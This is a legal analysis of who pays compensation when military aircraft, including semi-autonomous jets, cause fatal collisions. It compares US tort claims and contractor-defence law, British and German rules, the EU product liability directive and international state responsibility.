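The Federal Tort Claims Act makes the United States liable for the negligent or wrongful acts of federal employees doing their jobs, under the law of the state where the act occurred (Burrows 2008, *Federal Tort Claims Act*). The government is generally liable as a private person would be for the same act. It also takes the employee's place as defendant, so a family can't normally win damages from the supervisor personally.

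The Federal Tort Claims Act covers federal employees but not independent contractors. This limit matters especially for partly autonomous aircraft because the United States can deny liability for a coding error by a supplier's engineer or a steering error by a contractor's pilot. Victims' families would then have to sue the company or show that a federal employee was also careless.

The Act also excludes strict liability, which requires a defendant to pay for harm even if nobody was careless. In *Laird v. Nelms* (1972), a couple in North Carolina claimed that sonic booms from military aircraft had damaged their property. The Supreme Court ruled that the Act doesn't make the government liable for harm just because the activity that caused it was unusually dangerous. The Act therefore provides no compensation if a jet's software fails in a way that no careful federal employee could have prevented.

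### A claim from form to judgment

The family begins with an administrative claim, a written demand to the responsible agency for a specific sum. They have two years to file it. The agency can settle, refuse or do nothing, and after six months without an answer the family can sue. After a written refusal, they have six months to sue. They generally can't ask the court for more than they asked of the agency, so a family that guesses too low before it has seen the evidence may receive less than it could have.

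In court a judge decides the claim against the government without a jury. The family has to establish four things.

An armed force normally owes a duty of reasonable care to people in nearby aircraft and on the ground, because a private company flying a large drone would owe them the same duty.

**Breach.** The family must show that a federal employee fell below that standard, which can be difficult if the aircraft is secret. In 1948 a B-29 bomber testing secret electronics crashed in Georgia, and the dead included three civilian engineers on board. Their widows sued under the Act, and the Air Force refused to hand over its accident report. The Supreme Court upheld the refusal in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), and the widows settled for less than the trial court had awarded them. The report, which became public decades later, described maintenance failures and contained little about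 the electronics.

Causation requires that the breach contributed to the death, and that the conduct was careless because it risked that kind of harm. The breach need not be the only cause. If a planner assigns an aircraft the wrong height and this contributes to a fatal collision, the error meets the test even if better software would have saved everyone, because assigned heights are meant to prevent collisions.

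**Damages.** State law determines what a family can recover, which may include lost income, funeral costs and the loss of a parent's care. The Act rules out punitive damages and interest for the period before judgment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA)*. The Act also caps lawyers' fees at 20 per cent of an administrative settlement and 25 per cent of a court award or a settlement reached after a suit is filed.

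### Why a wrong altitude is easier to sue over

The most important exception for these aircraft protects discretionary functions, meaning choices that involve public policy. According to the statutory text in PolicyRisk's *Title 28, §2680*, it applies "whether or not the discretion involved be abused", so a family harmed by a bad policy decision may have no claim.

Courts apply a two-step test, which the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA)* discusses. They first ask whether the employee had a choice. An employee who breaks a specific, mandatory rule had none. If there was a choice, courts then ask whether it was the kind that policy considerations can influence, such as cost, military need or the balance between safety and performance. In *United States v. Gaubert* (1991), the Supreme Court gave the example of an official who drives carelessly on government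 business and hits another car. The choices the official makes while driving are not policy choices.

Typing the wrong altitude into a mission file resembles careless driving, because the error involves no policy choice. Officials who field an imperfect sensor, however, may have compared its price, weight and delivery date with those of a better one and concluded that the Air Force needed the jets sooner. The Supreme Court stated in 1988 that choosing a design for military equipment is a discretionary function, so a judge might have to dismiss a claim over the sensor even if the choice seemed reckless.

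Claims Journal's *Army Report Cites Systematic Failures in Helicopter And Jet Collision* (2026) describes improper maintenance that stopped the helicopter in the Washington collision from broadcasting its position. That maintenance probably wasn't a policy decision, but deciding which helicopters should get a collision-avoidance system looks like one.

Many decisions fall somewhere in between. Suppose engineers told the unit to keep the jet away from light aircraft, and the unit forgot. Some courts, including the federal appeals court for the western states, may protect the government from lawsuits over how it designed a safety measure, but usually not over how it carried the measure out. In those courts, the family would have a stronger claim over the forgotten restriction than over the sensor.

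The family may also have a claim if an official broke an approval rule. In the sample case, a squadron commander who accepted the sensor's design risk alone may have exceeded their authority under the Defense Department's risk standard. If the standard was mandatory for that programme, the commander had no discretion to accept the risk, and the exception shouldn't protect the decision. The family would still have to prove that going to the right official would have changed the outcome, because the missing signature didn't cause the deaths if that official would have signed anyway.

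This exception will probably matter more as software takes over more of the flying, because more accidents will begin with earlier decisions about sensors, testing or acceptable risk, which the government can defend as policy. Fewer will begin with a pilot's mistake, which a family can sue over.

### War, foreign countries and service members

The United States also keeps its immunity for combatant activities "during time of war" (govinfo). Courts haven't always required a formal declaration of war. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court used this exception to reject claims over the Iranian airliner that a US warship shot down in 1988, although Congress had not declared war. The warship fired deliberately at a misidentified target, but the exception could equally cover a drone that, on its way to a battle, accidentally hits an airliner. It shouldn't cover a collision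 during a training flight over Nevada.

The Federal Tort Claims Act also excludes claims that arise in a foreign country. The Supreme Court held in *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004) that this exclusion covers any injury suffered abroad, even if the negligence occurred in the United States. If a supervisor in Nevada carelessly flew a jet into a house in another country, the family couldn't claim under the Act, although separate programmes for overseas claims might pay them.

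In *Feres v. United States* (1950), the Supreme Court barred service members from suing the government for injuries that Burrows describes as "incident to service", and barred their families from suing over such deaths. Both groups depend on military benefits instead. The bar doesn't cover every injury or death of a service member. In 1949 the Court had allowed a claim by soldiers on leave whose car collided with an Army truck, so the family of an airman killed in a private aeroplane while on holiday might well have a valid claim.

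### United 736 and Hughes Airwest 706

Courts dealt with claims over collisions between military jets and airliners long before software flew any of these aircraft. On 21 April 1958, an Air Force F-100 on a training flight from Nellis Air Force Base hit United Airlines Flight 736, a DC-7 flying along an airway near Las Vegas. All 49 people on the two aircraft died. Civil investigators blamed the high closing speed, the limits of human vision, and the failure of Nellis and the civil aviation authority to reduce a known danger.

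The families sued both United and the government, and the trial court found both negligent. In *United Air Lines v. Wiener* (1964), the appeals court rejected the government's argument that the discretionary exception protected it. The exception covered the policy decision to train pilots to fly on instruments, but not carelessness in conducting that training near an airway. The same reasoning would help a family whose relatives died because a unit sent a semi-autonomous jet through busy airspace without telling controllers. It would help less if the family challenged only the Air Force's decision to buy the jet.

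On 6 June 1971 a Marine Corps F-4 collided with Hughes Airwest Flight 706, a DC-9 climbing out of Los Angeles. Fifty people died, and only the fighter's radar officer survived. The NTSB found that each crew had failed to see and avoid the other, though neither had more than a marginal chance of doing so. The F-4's transponder was broken, and its crew hadn't asked controllers for radar advisories. A family would have had difficulty showing that the fighter crew should have seen the airliner, but could more easily have shown that the crew should have asked controllers for help. The judicial panel that coordinates related federal lawsuits brought the resulting cases together, but the litigation produced much less published law than the United case.

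### The Washington lawsuits

In September 2025, the family of Casey Crafton, a passenger on the airliner, filed the first lawsuit over the Washington collision. It named the government, American Airlines and its subsidiary PSA Airlines, which operated the flight. TravelMole's *First DC crash lawsuit filed* (2025) reported that other families had filed the claim forms required before suing the government.

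On 17 December 2025 the Justice Department answered the Crafton complaint in a 209-page filing. It admitted that the United States had breached its duty of care and that the breach had caused the accident, according to Bloomberg's *US Admits Liability in Chopper-Jet Crash Over Potomac River* (2025). The helicopter pilots had failed to keep a safe distance from the jet by eye. CNN reported that the department also admitted that an air traffic controller "did not comply" with an FAA order.

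The government admitted less about the controllers than some reports suggested. The Associated Press' *U.S. government admits negligence in DC midair collision that killed 67 people* (2025) describes the government as liable partly because the controller had violated procedures. But in its filing, as quoted in AVweb's *Government Acknowledges Role in DCA Collision*, the government denied that any negligence by the tower controllers caused the crash. The two accounts are compatible if the controller broke a rule and the collision would have happened anyway. The government also denied that the airspace was an "accident waiting to happen".

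The dispute about the controllers has a limited effect on the families' compensation, because the Army crew and the controllers were all federal employees and the government pays for either group's negligence. The government's admission about the helicopter pilots means the families do not have to prove duty, breach and causation against it, but damages and the airlines' role remain in dispute. The denials may matter more to people who want the courts to establish what was wrong with the whole system.

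The families could have found it harder to win on their wider allegations. In their master complaint, they accuse the Army of managing risk poorly, not dealing with known altimeter errors and failing to respond to repeated close encounters near the airport (Wisner Baum, *One Year After DCA Midair Disaster, Families Fight for Accountability*, 2026). The government could have defended some of those decisions as policy, but it was much harder to defend a crew that was flying above its assigned altitude and didn't avoid an airliner.

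The filing suggested that the airlines and the jet's pilots might share responsibility, the Associated Press reported. American argued that it had broken no federal standard and that the families should pursue the government. Judge Ana Reyes, who is handling the consolidated cases, scheduled a hearing for 27 February 2026 on the airlines' motions to dismiss (Legal Newsline's *Judge on D.C. mid-air crash cases tells lawyers to shut up*) and a trial for April 2027 (AVweb's *Judge Sets 2027 Trial in Fatal D.C. Midair Collision Case*).

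In August 2026 American and PSA settled their claims that the government should share or reimburse any damages they had to pay (Chiem, 2026, *Feds Settle American Airlines Claims Over DC Midair Collision*). That settlement concerns how the defendants divide the cost, not how much the families receive. The case is good evidence that the Act can work when a crew makes an identifiable mistake on a domestic training flight, but it gives little guidance on a collision in which software chose the flight path and every person followed the rules.

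### Negligence in Britain, strict liability in Germany

The UK's Crown Proceedings Act 1947 lets people sue the government for the wrongs of its employees much as they could sue a private employer. Someone harmed by a military aircraft generally has to prove negligence. Section 76 of the Civil Aviation Act 1982 imposes strict liability for damage on the ground, but it may not cover military aircraft, because the Act does not automatically apply all its rules to aircraft in the Crown's service.

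British courts also recognise combat immunity, under which the armed forces owe no duty of care in active operations against an enemy. An influential Australian case arose in 1939, when an Australian warship sailing at night without lights hit a merchant ship, the *Coptic*. Australia's High Court held in 1940 that no duty of care would apply if the warship was actively operating against the enemy. In *Smith v Ministry of Defence* (2013), the UK Supreme Court interpreted the immunity narrowly. It allowed soldiers' families to pursue claims about equipment and training decisions made well before the fighting, but warned against imposing unrealistic duties on the armed forces.

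A British family might get further than an American one with a claim about an imperfect sensor, because Britain has no statute equivalent to the American discretionary exception. However, British judges are also reluctant to second-guess political decisions about defence spending, and the family would still have to prove that the decision was careless.

Section 33 of Germany's aviation act, the Luftverkehrsgesetz, makes an aircraft's keeper, usually whoever operates it on their own account, liable when an accident in its operation kills or injures somebody who isn't on board, or damages their property. Section 53 extends this liability to military aircraft and removes the financial ceilings that section 37 sets for civil ones. If a Bundeswehr drone falls on a house, the owner can therefore claim compensation without knowing whether an engine, a supervisor or a line of code failed.

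Proof of what happened can still affect the amount of compensation. A court can reduce the award if the victim was partly at fault, and section 41 divides the cost of a collision between the aircraft's keepers largely according to how far each aircraft caused the damage. It is less clear how German liability law applies to fighting abroad. In a 2016 ruling on a deliberate airstrike at Kunduz in Afghanistan, the Federal Court of Justice held that the ordinary rules on officials' liability didn't cover the Bundeswehr's armed operations abroad.

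### The sample case at 10 million dollars

Suppose the deaths of the two people in the light aeroplane cause losses of $10 million and neither victim was at fault. German awards for a death are often much lower than American ones, but assuming that every country's courts would value the losses equally shows how far compensation depends on the liability rule.

| What went wrong | US, under the Federal Tort Claims Act | UK | Germany |
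|---|---|---|---|
| The planner carelessly entered the wrong height | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| The height was right, but officials accepted a weak sensor as a policy choice | Probably nothing | $10 million if the court finds actionable negligence; otherwise nothing | $10 million |
| A rare software fault occurred although everyone took care | Nothing | Nothing | $10 million |
| The jet was fighting in a war at the time | Nothing | Probably nothing | Uncertain |

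In the original sample case, the American families should sue over the height first. If they win on that, the planner's mistake is enough to support the whole award, even though the exception may protect the sensor decision. After the maximum legal fee of 25 per cent, they would keep $7.5 million.

If the height had been correct, the families would have to rely on the sensor decision. If their lawyers saw a 30 per cent chance of defeating the exception and then winning, a claim for a $10 million loss would be worth about $3 million on average before fees, and the government could reasonably offer to settle for that amount. The exception therefore reduces what families receive even when the case settles before a judge applies it.

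### Paying without proof of fault

The German result seems fairer to the victims. They didn't choose to share airspace with an experimental jet, and the state flew it for the benefit of the whole country. The state also holds most of the evidence and can classify some of it. Under a no-fault rule, a family can receive compensation without having to reconstruct how a radar tracker behaved.

A no-fault rule also avoids the main problem that the discretionary function exception is meant to prevent, which is judges second-guessing policy. Under strict liability, a judge doesn't have to decide whether the Air Force should have bought a better sensor. The Air Force can keep its policy as long as the government pays for the harm.

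American law already provides a limited form of no-fault compensation. The Military Claims Act allows the armed forces to pay for harm from "noncombat activities", which can include training flights, without proof of negligence. But the military decides these claims itself, and courts generally won't review its decisions, so a family has much less security than a right to payment would give.

A full right to compensation would probably cost the state a modest amount in most years. If each jet has a 1 in 1,000 lifetime risk of a fatal collision, as assumed earlier, a fleet of 1,000 would be expected to have one. At $10 million, that collision would cost about 1 per cent of the $996.5 million that the Air Force requested to buy these aircraft in 2027 alone. However, the estimate depends heavily on how many people are killed. At $5 million a person, a collision that killed 150 people on an airliner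 would cost $750 million. A government can absorb such a loss more easily than the families can, but the risk of one is a reason to budget for rare disasters instead of relying on the average.

Opponents also worry that automatic payment would make the armed forces less careful, because the state would pay the same amount whether or not anyone was negligent. But the state would still save money by preventing collisions. Suppose a $50,000 ground radar would reduce the chance of a $10 million collision from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. A state that must pay for every collision has a financial reason to buy the radar, because it would save an expected $100,000 in compensation, but a state that expects an exception to protect it from paying has no such reason.

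More seriously, the people who make these decisions may never bear the cost. The US Treasury's Judgment Fund, rather than the Air Force's budget, pays most court awards under the Federal Tort Claims Act. A no-fault scheme funded in the same way would give commanders little reason to change anything. Congress could charge at least part of each payment to the service that flew the aircraft, although a very large charge might reduce spending on training or maintenance and make later flights more dangerous.

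Families may also lose information if a payment ends their lawsuit. A court can order the government to produce documents and officers to testify, while a claims office can send a cheque without explaining anything. This is a good reason not to make families give up their right to sue in order to be paid. A better scheme would pay proven losses promptly, let families still sue for negligence, and deduct the payment from any later award. It would cost more than a scheme that ended all litigation, but families wouldn't have to choose between being paid and finding out what happened.

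## Claims against the manufacturer and the software supplier

A family can also sue the companies that built the aircraft and wrote its software. These claims matter most when the state is immune, for example because officials chose a weak sensor as a matter of policy. In the United States, a supplier can often defend itself by showing that the government approved the design, so a single official decision may defeat the claims against both the state and the supplier.

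### Design, manufacture and warnings

American product liability law is mainly state law and varies between states. Most states recognise three kinds of defect, and for each the family must also prove that the defect contributed to the death.

| Claim | What the family must usually show | Possible example in the sample case |
|---|---|---|
| Design defect | A reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk | The software ignored everything slower than 130 knots when a better filter was feasible |
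| Manufacturing defect | This aircraft differed from its intended design | A technician installed a corrupted copy of the software |
| Failure to warn | The supplier gave no adequate warning of a foreseeable danger | Engineers knew about the 130-knot cut-off but didn't mention it |

A company can be liable for a manufacturing defect even if it took all reasonable care. In the sample case, the supplier had reported that the sensor performed poorly against small aircraft, so a failure-to-warn claim would be weak unless the supplier had withheld something more specific.

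A coding error could count as a manufacturing defect, because the code isn't what the engineers intended, or as a design defect, because every jet in the fleet carries the same error. The classification can decide a case, because suppliers of military equipment have a much better defence against design claims. In *Harduvel v. General Dynamics* (1989), the widow of an F-16 pilot blamed chafed wiring for his crash and won at trial. A federal appeals court overturned the award because it regarded the chafing as a design problem, not a mistake in building one aircraft. A court that followed this reasoning would probably treat a fleet-wide software bug as a design defect too.

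### Which version was defective

The family has to prove that the software version flying the aircraft was defective. If engineers correct the code after the collision, federal courts generally won't let the family use the correction as proof of the defect, because allowing this would discourage companies from making repairs. The family can use the correction to show that a safer design was feasible if the supplier disputes that.

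A software update can also help the family's claim. If the previous version would have kept the light aeroplane's track and the new one discarded it, the supplier had already built the safer alternative. The supplier would then have to show that the update prevented some other danger that justified the change.

If the supplier had instead delivered a correction that the unit didn't install, the supplier would blame the unit. The family might then have a good negligence claim against the government, because forgetting to install an update is unlikely to count as a policy decision.

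### Boyle v. United Technologies

On 27 April 1983 a Marine Corps helicopter crashed off the coast of Virginia during a training exercise. Its copilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, Sikorsky, partly because the escape hatch opened outwards, so water pressure could hold it shut. A jury awarded him $725,000, but an appeals court overturned the award.

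In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court established the contractor defence, which can protect a supplier from suit when the government approved the design. A supplier isn't liable for a design defect in military equipment if:

- the government approved reasonably precise specifications
- the equipment met those specifications
- the supplier warned the government about dangers that the supplier knew of and the government did not.

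The Court based the defence on the discretionary function exception, which already protects officials' design choices. It also reasoned that suppliers would charge the government more to cover the cost of lawsuits. Arnold & Porter's *Covering the Contractors* (2017), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, repeats this point.

The defence doesn't cover every government order. If an official orders a stock helicopter by model number, the government hasn't made a real decision about the design of its hatch. If the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity, the manufacturer can meet the contract and still include a safety feature that state law requires.

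Justice William Brennan, dissenting, objected that official approval might be "no more than a rubber stamp". He also pointed out that the defence would bar claims by civilians, including families whose children might have died if the helicopter had crashed on the beach. This objection is especially strong when an aircraft collides with civilians, because the victims neither joined the armed forces nor qualify for military benefits.

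The Court rejected a stricter test that would have required a supplier that played a large part in the design to tell the government about safer alternatives as well as dangers. The majority thought this would discourage suppliers from helping with design. The stricter test would suit autonomy software better, because a supplier probably knows far more than a purchasing official about other ways to build it.

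### Learned behaviour that no specification describes

Engineers train some software on examples instead of writing every rule it follows. Suppose the jet's software learned in training to treat slow radar tracks as birds, although nobody asked for this behaviour and it is not in any specification.

The supplier would struggle to show that the government approved a precise specification if officials approved only a target, such as tracking 95 per cent of light aircraft. Like the air conditioner's cooling capacity, such a target leaves the supplier free to choose the method, and no official considered the rule about slow tracks.

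The supplier could reply that the government approved the learning system and didn't need to approve every behaviour it produced. A similar argument succeeded after an Osprey, a military aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, crashed and killed a marine, Matthew Determan. His estate blamed the system meant to keep sand out of the engines. According to Mondaq's *The Ninth Circuit Upholds Dismissal of Marine Helicopter Crash Suit*, it argued that the government had to approve the effects of reactive sand on the system, not just the system itself. The court disagreed. Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Immune for Osprey Aircraft Crash That Killed Marine* reports that officials had approved a detailed specification, not just performance standards.

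The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the government contractor defence in a 2010 case about flood damage in New Orleans because the specifications for the contractor's work weren't reasonably precise. A supplier of learned software would have a good argument for the defence if officials had examined the training data, seen how often the software lost track of slow aircraft and accepted that weakness in return for fewer false alarms. If officials had approved only an overall score, that would be much weaker evidence of a government decision.

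Whether the software met its specifications may depend on its average performance. If the contract allows it to lose track of 5 per cent of light aircraft and it loses track of 4 per cent, it conforms, even though it lost the aeroplane that the jet hit. But if an overnight update before the flight raised that rate to 7 per cent, the equipment that flew no longer met the contract, and the supplier can't rely on tests of the earlier version.

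The duty to warn covers only dangers the supplier knew about. The Court included it so that suppliers wouldn't hide dangers, but it also gives them an incentive not to test, because a supplier that never tested its software against slow aircraft would have nothing to report. The government can reduce this problem by requiring specified tests in the contract, since a supplier that skips them can't show it met its obligations.

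How specific a warning is also matters. A commander warned of "poor performance against small aircraft" might avoid areas with many light aeroplanes. A commander told that the jet discards every track below 130 knots would also know that a larger aeroplane flying slowly was at risk. The supplier might lose the defence if engineers knew the exact cut-off but disclosed only the general weakness.

### Hencely v. Fluor

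*Has the law of products liability kept up with current military contractor* (Washington Journal of Law, Technology & Arts, 2025) observed that courts had mostly expanded the contractor defence since *Boyle*. Some had gone further and blocked almost every injury claim against contractors working under military command in a war, even when a contractor had disobeyed its instructions.

The Supreme Court rejected that wartime rule in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). In 2016 a Taliban operative employed by a Fluor subcontractor carried out a suicide bombing at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier, confronted the bomber before he reached a larger crowd, and the blast fractured Hencely's skull and injured his brain. The Army's investigation found Fluor primarily responsible because it had failed to supervise the bomber as military rules required.

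The Court voted six to three to allow Hencely's negligence claims to continue. It held that Boyle protects a contractor only when the government directed the conduct that the victim is suing over. According to the majority, a contractor would generally have no protection if the specifications did not address the alleged defect. Morrison Foerster's *No Orders, No Preemption* (2026) describes this as a change from a categorical rule to a "conduct-specific inquiry".

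If a contractor's pilot ignored a military height limit and flew a drone into a house near a battlefield, killing people inside, the government would probably be immune because of the war. Before Hencely, some courts would have protected the contractor as well, but the victims' families could now argue that the military had forbidden the conduct that caused the deaths. The decision also helps families who sue over behaviour that the software learned and officials never considered.

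Hencely concerned a contractor performing services, and it left Boyle's three conditions in place. A software supplier that followed a detailed military design can still rely on those conditions. A supplier may also argue that an order to use its software included an order to accept the software's known failures.

Justice Samuel Alito warned in his dissent that contractors would defend themselves by blaming the military, and that commanders might have to testify about sensitive wartime decisions. This could easily happen after a drone collision, because the supplier would want to know who had approved the flight and what warnings that person had received. But complete protection for contractors would also cover those that ignored the commander's instructions. Judges can restrict access to secret evidence without dismissing every claim.

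The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) notes that Congress already protects contractors by statute for atomic weapons testing. Congress could change the result by passing a similar law for combat activities, or one that protects only contractors following specific government commands.

### One aircraft, several suppliers

Boyle's father also blamed Sikorsky's repair of a device in the helicopter's automatic flight controls. That claim failed because he hadn't proved that Sikorsky's work, rather than the Navy's, had caused the alleged malfunction. A family suing over a collaborative combat aircraft could have the same difficulty proving whether the airframe manufacturer, the autonomy supplier, the radar supplier or the unit that loaded the settings caused a malfunction.

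Products can each meet their specifications and still fail when combined. A fighter-style autopilot restricts how hard the aircraft can manoeuvre, and the limits change with speed, as the president of General Atomics' aircraft business told Aviation Week. Suppose the mission software is designed for the jet to pull up with an extra 1 g, but the autopilot allows only half that. In 4.1 seconds the jet would climb about 135 feet instead of 270. The autonomy supplier could say its software commanded a safe climb, and the airframe manufacturer could say it protected the aircraft from excessive stress. The family would need the document that set out what each program could rely on the other to do, and would need to find out who wrote and tested it.

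A new product also has little history for an expert to study. The same executive said that General Atomics had about 43 flights on the autopilot behind the YFQ-42A crash, compared with nearly 700,000 on its standard one. Even 43 flights without a failure would be consistent with a failure rate as high as 7 per cent.

Suing every supplier reduces the risk of choosing the wrong one, but it doesn't overcome the contractor defence. In 2007 an Army Chinook helicopter crashed in Afghanistan after an engine failed, killing eight people and injuring 14. Investigators suspected an unexpected shutdown of the digital engine control, according to the judgment on Justia. The victims' side sued Boeing, Honeywell and Goodrich, among others. According to Willamette Law Online's *Getz v. The Boeing Company* (2011), the appeals court held that the contractor defence applied.

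### Indemnities and prices

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's liability. An airframe manufacturer can require its software supplier to reimburse any damages caused by the software, or the supplier can negotiate a limit on what it owes. These contracts divide the cost between the companies, but they generally can't reduce the rights of a family that never signed them.

The government can also agree to indemnify a contractor or pay its liabilities to third parties, as the Congressional Research Service's *Tort Suits Against Federal Contractors* (2014) explains. Public Law 85-804 permits indemnities for unusually hazardous risks. The standard clause covers losses that insurance doesn't pay, except those caused by wilful misconduct or bad faith among the contractor's senior managers. An indemnity therefore lets a family recover damages from a solvent company at public expense.

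Without an indemnity, a supplier will try to include the risk in its price. Assume, as before, that a fleet of 1,000 jets causes one fatal collision over its lifetime. If the supplier's share is $2 million, it needs to add only $2,000 to the price of each jet. If the collision is with an airliner and the supplier's share is 20 per cent of $750 million, it needs to add $150,000. The Court's concern about prices is therefore weak for small accidents but more serious for a disaster that could bankrupt a small software company.

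### Military products under the EU directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) requires member states to make manufacturers liable for defective products, explicitly including software, without proof of carelessness. It applies to products first supplied after 8 December 2026, a date that the Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed from 9 December.

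The directive has no general exemption for military products. Its exclusions cover nuclear accidents and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Its introductory notes treat products made for a publicly funded service as commercial, so a company that sells a jet to a European air force would probably be covered. The air force probably wouldn't be liable under the directive, since military flying isn't a commercial activity. An American jet that only flies over Europe may also not be covered, because nobody supplied it to the European market.

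Learned behaviour is a much weaker excuse under these rules than under Boyle. According to the European Union's introductory notes, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm. A manufacturer can escape liability for an undiscoverable defect, but it must prove that the most advanced available knowledge couldn't have revealed the defect, so it can't rely on its own failure to look.

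The manufacturer also remains liable for defects in updates it supplies or authorises. The law firm Freshfields describes this as the end of the "factory gate principle" for digital products, under which courts judged a product by its condition when it left the factory. An update that substantially changes a jet can make it a new product, so an aircraft supplied before December 2026 might later come under the directive.

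A manufacturer has a defence if complying with legal requirements caused the defect. A military specification in a contract probably doesn't count as a legal requirement, because the company chose to sign the contract. A supplier of one component has a better defence if the defect came from the design of the whole aircraft or from the airframe manufacturer's instructions.

The directive also makes proof easier. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the family shows that the defect or link is likely. However, the disclosure rule covers only evidence that the defendant has, and the air force may hold the flight log. EU treaties also let governments withhold information to protect essential security interests, so it is uncertain how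 much these rules would help after a secret flight.

### Who pays the supplier's 2 million dollars

In the sample case, total losses are $10 million, and each death is assumed to account for $5 million. A court finds that the light aeroplane's pilot had carelessly switched off a working position transmitter. It assigns 70 per cent of the fault to the state, 20 per cent to the software supplier and 10 per cent to the pilot, so their shares of the losses are $7 million, $2 million and $1 million.

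The pilot's family loses half of that last $1 million from its own award, and the passenger's family can claim the other half from the pilot's estate or insurer. A few American states would instead bar the pilot's family from recovering anything because the pilot was partly at fault.

Under several liability, each party pays only its own share. Under joint liability, a family can collect its full award from any liable party, which can then seek contributions from the others. If the contractor defence succeeds, the state generally can't recover the supplier's share, because the supplier isn't legally liable to the families.

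| Result, in millions of dollars | State bears | Supplier bears | Pilot's side bears | Families lose because of the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The defence fails | 7 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| The defence succeeds, several liability | 7 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| The defence succeeds, joint liability | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Some states don't assign fault to a party that is immune from suit. If a court left out the supplier, it would divide the whole loss 7 to 1 between the state and the pilot. Even under several liability, the families wouldn't lose the supplier's share, because the state would bear $8.75 million and the pilot's side $1.25 million.

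Joint liability gives the fairest result here, because the defence exists to protect the government's own design decision. But it can be harsh on a party with little of the fault. If the state were also immune, the passenger's family could demand the full $5 million from the estate of a pilot who was 10 per cent at fault. Some states avoid this by limiting joint liability to parties with a large share of the fault. A state that was 70 per cent responsible would still be jointly liable under such a rule.

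Under the EU directive, the passenger's family could claim the full $5 million from the supplier, even though the state was also careless. The supplier would then have to seek the state's share under national law.

Under several liability, an indemnity shifts the benefit of the American defence from the supplier to the government. If the government had promised to cover the supplier's liability, it would pay $9 million when the defence failed, which is its own $7 million plus the supplier's $2 million. When the defence succeeded, the government would pay only its own $7 million, and the families would not recover the other $2 million.

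## When another country's people or aircraft are hit

The Federal Tort Claims Act excludes claims that arise abroad, so a family in another country may have to rely on an agreement between governments, or on its own government demanding payment from the government that flew the aircraft. Such a demand depends on international law, under which it is usually easy to show that a military aircraft's conduct counts as its state's conduct, but much harder to show that the state broke a rule.

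### Whose conduct it is

The International Law Commission (2001), a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the general rules in its articles on state responsibility. The articles aren't a treaty, but international courts treat most of them as existing law. A state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations.

The conduct of a state's organs, including its armed forces, counts as the state's own. Under article 7, this is true even when an organ exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions, provided it is acting in its official capacity. A pilot who flies below the permitted height on a training mission, for example, still acts for the state.

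Members of the armed force chose the aircraft, loaded its instructions and launched it, and the state answers for those acts and for any failure to keep the aircraft under control. A claimant therefore doesn't need to treat the software, which is neither a state organ nor a person, as an official. It would also be odd if a state had to answer when a pilot disobeyed orders but not when software executed them badly.

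A state's responsibility is more open to dispute when a company's employees fly the aircraft. The International Law Commission (2007) explains in its commentary on the articles that private people act for a state when they follow its instructions or when it directs or controls the specific operation. A contractor's pilot who lands a Reaper on Air Force orders would probably meet this test. A supplier's engineer who wrote faulty code two years earlier probably wouldn't, but the state would still be responsible for its own decision to fly with that code.

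Sometimes it is hard to find out who was involved. In January 2026, North Korea announced that it had brought down a South Korean surveillance drone. South Korea first denied any official role, but investigators later found that civilians had flown drones with help from an intelligence employee and serving soldiers. The Whistler's *South Korea President Regrets ‘Reckless’ Drone Incursion Into North Korea* (2026) quotes President Lee Jae-myung as saying that his government did not intend this. Even without that intention, the soldiers' conduct could count as South Korea's if they used their official positions to help.

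### Consent and breach

A claimant has to identify an obligation that the state breached, because no general rule of international law makes a state pay whenever its aircraft hurts foreigners. The most useful obligation is to fly over another country only with its consent. Article 3(c) of the Chicago Convention forbids state aircraft to fly over another country without its authorisation or outside the terms it set. The International Court of Justice held in 1986 that unauthorised flights by government aircraft also infringe a country's sovereignty under customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

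Article 8 of the convention separately requires special authorisation to fly a pilotless aircraft over another country. Since most of the convention applies only to civil aircraft, a government complaining about a military drone has a safer argument under article 3(c).

A state that sends a drone into another country without consent normally breaches its obligation to that country when the drone crosses the border, even if nobody was careless. Consent excuses only flights within the agreed limits. Suppose the collision in the sample case happened over Italy, which had allowed the American jet to use the return route at the correct height. The planner's error put the jet 1,000 feet too low, so Italy's consent did not cover the flight. If the height had been right and only the sensor had failed, Italy would have to rely on a different obligation, such as the duty to regulate military flights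 with due regard for civil aircraft. That breach would be far harder to prove than an error in height, because Italy would have to show that American regulations were inadequate.

Article 23 of the Commission's articles excuses a state's breach if an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond the state's control made compliance materially impossible. The usual example is a storm that blows a military aircraft across a border. The excuse fails if the state helped to cause the situation or had assumed the risk. A lost link would rarely qualify, because designers expect links to fail and plan for it. Even if the excuse is valid, the state may still owe compensation for material loss under article 27.

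### Falling aircraft and falling satellites

The Rome Convention of 1952 makes the operator of a foreign aircraft pay for damage on the ground without proof of fault, up to limits based on the aircraft's weight. This rule would suit victims of a software failure, but article 26 excludes military, customs and police aircraft. Only about 50 countries have joined the convention, and the United States has not.

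Victims are in a stronger position if a satellite hits them. Under the space liability convention of 1972, the launching state is "absolutely liable" for damage that its space object causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight. In 1978 a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite, Cosmos 954, scattered radioactive debris across northern Canada. Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars, and the Soviet Union agreed in 1981 to pay 3 million.

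If a foreign military satellite had hit the light aeroplane in the sample case, the victims' government would only have needed to prove the damage and identify the launching state. Because a military jet hit it, their government must also prove a breach. This difference is hard to justify to the victims, who could not have protected themselves from either. A more likely explanation is that few countries were launching satellites in 1972, while every government with an air force would have had to accept strict liability for its military aircraft.

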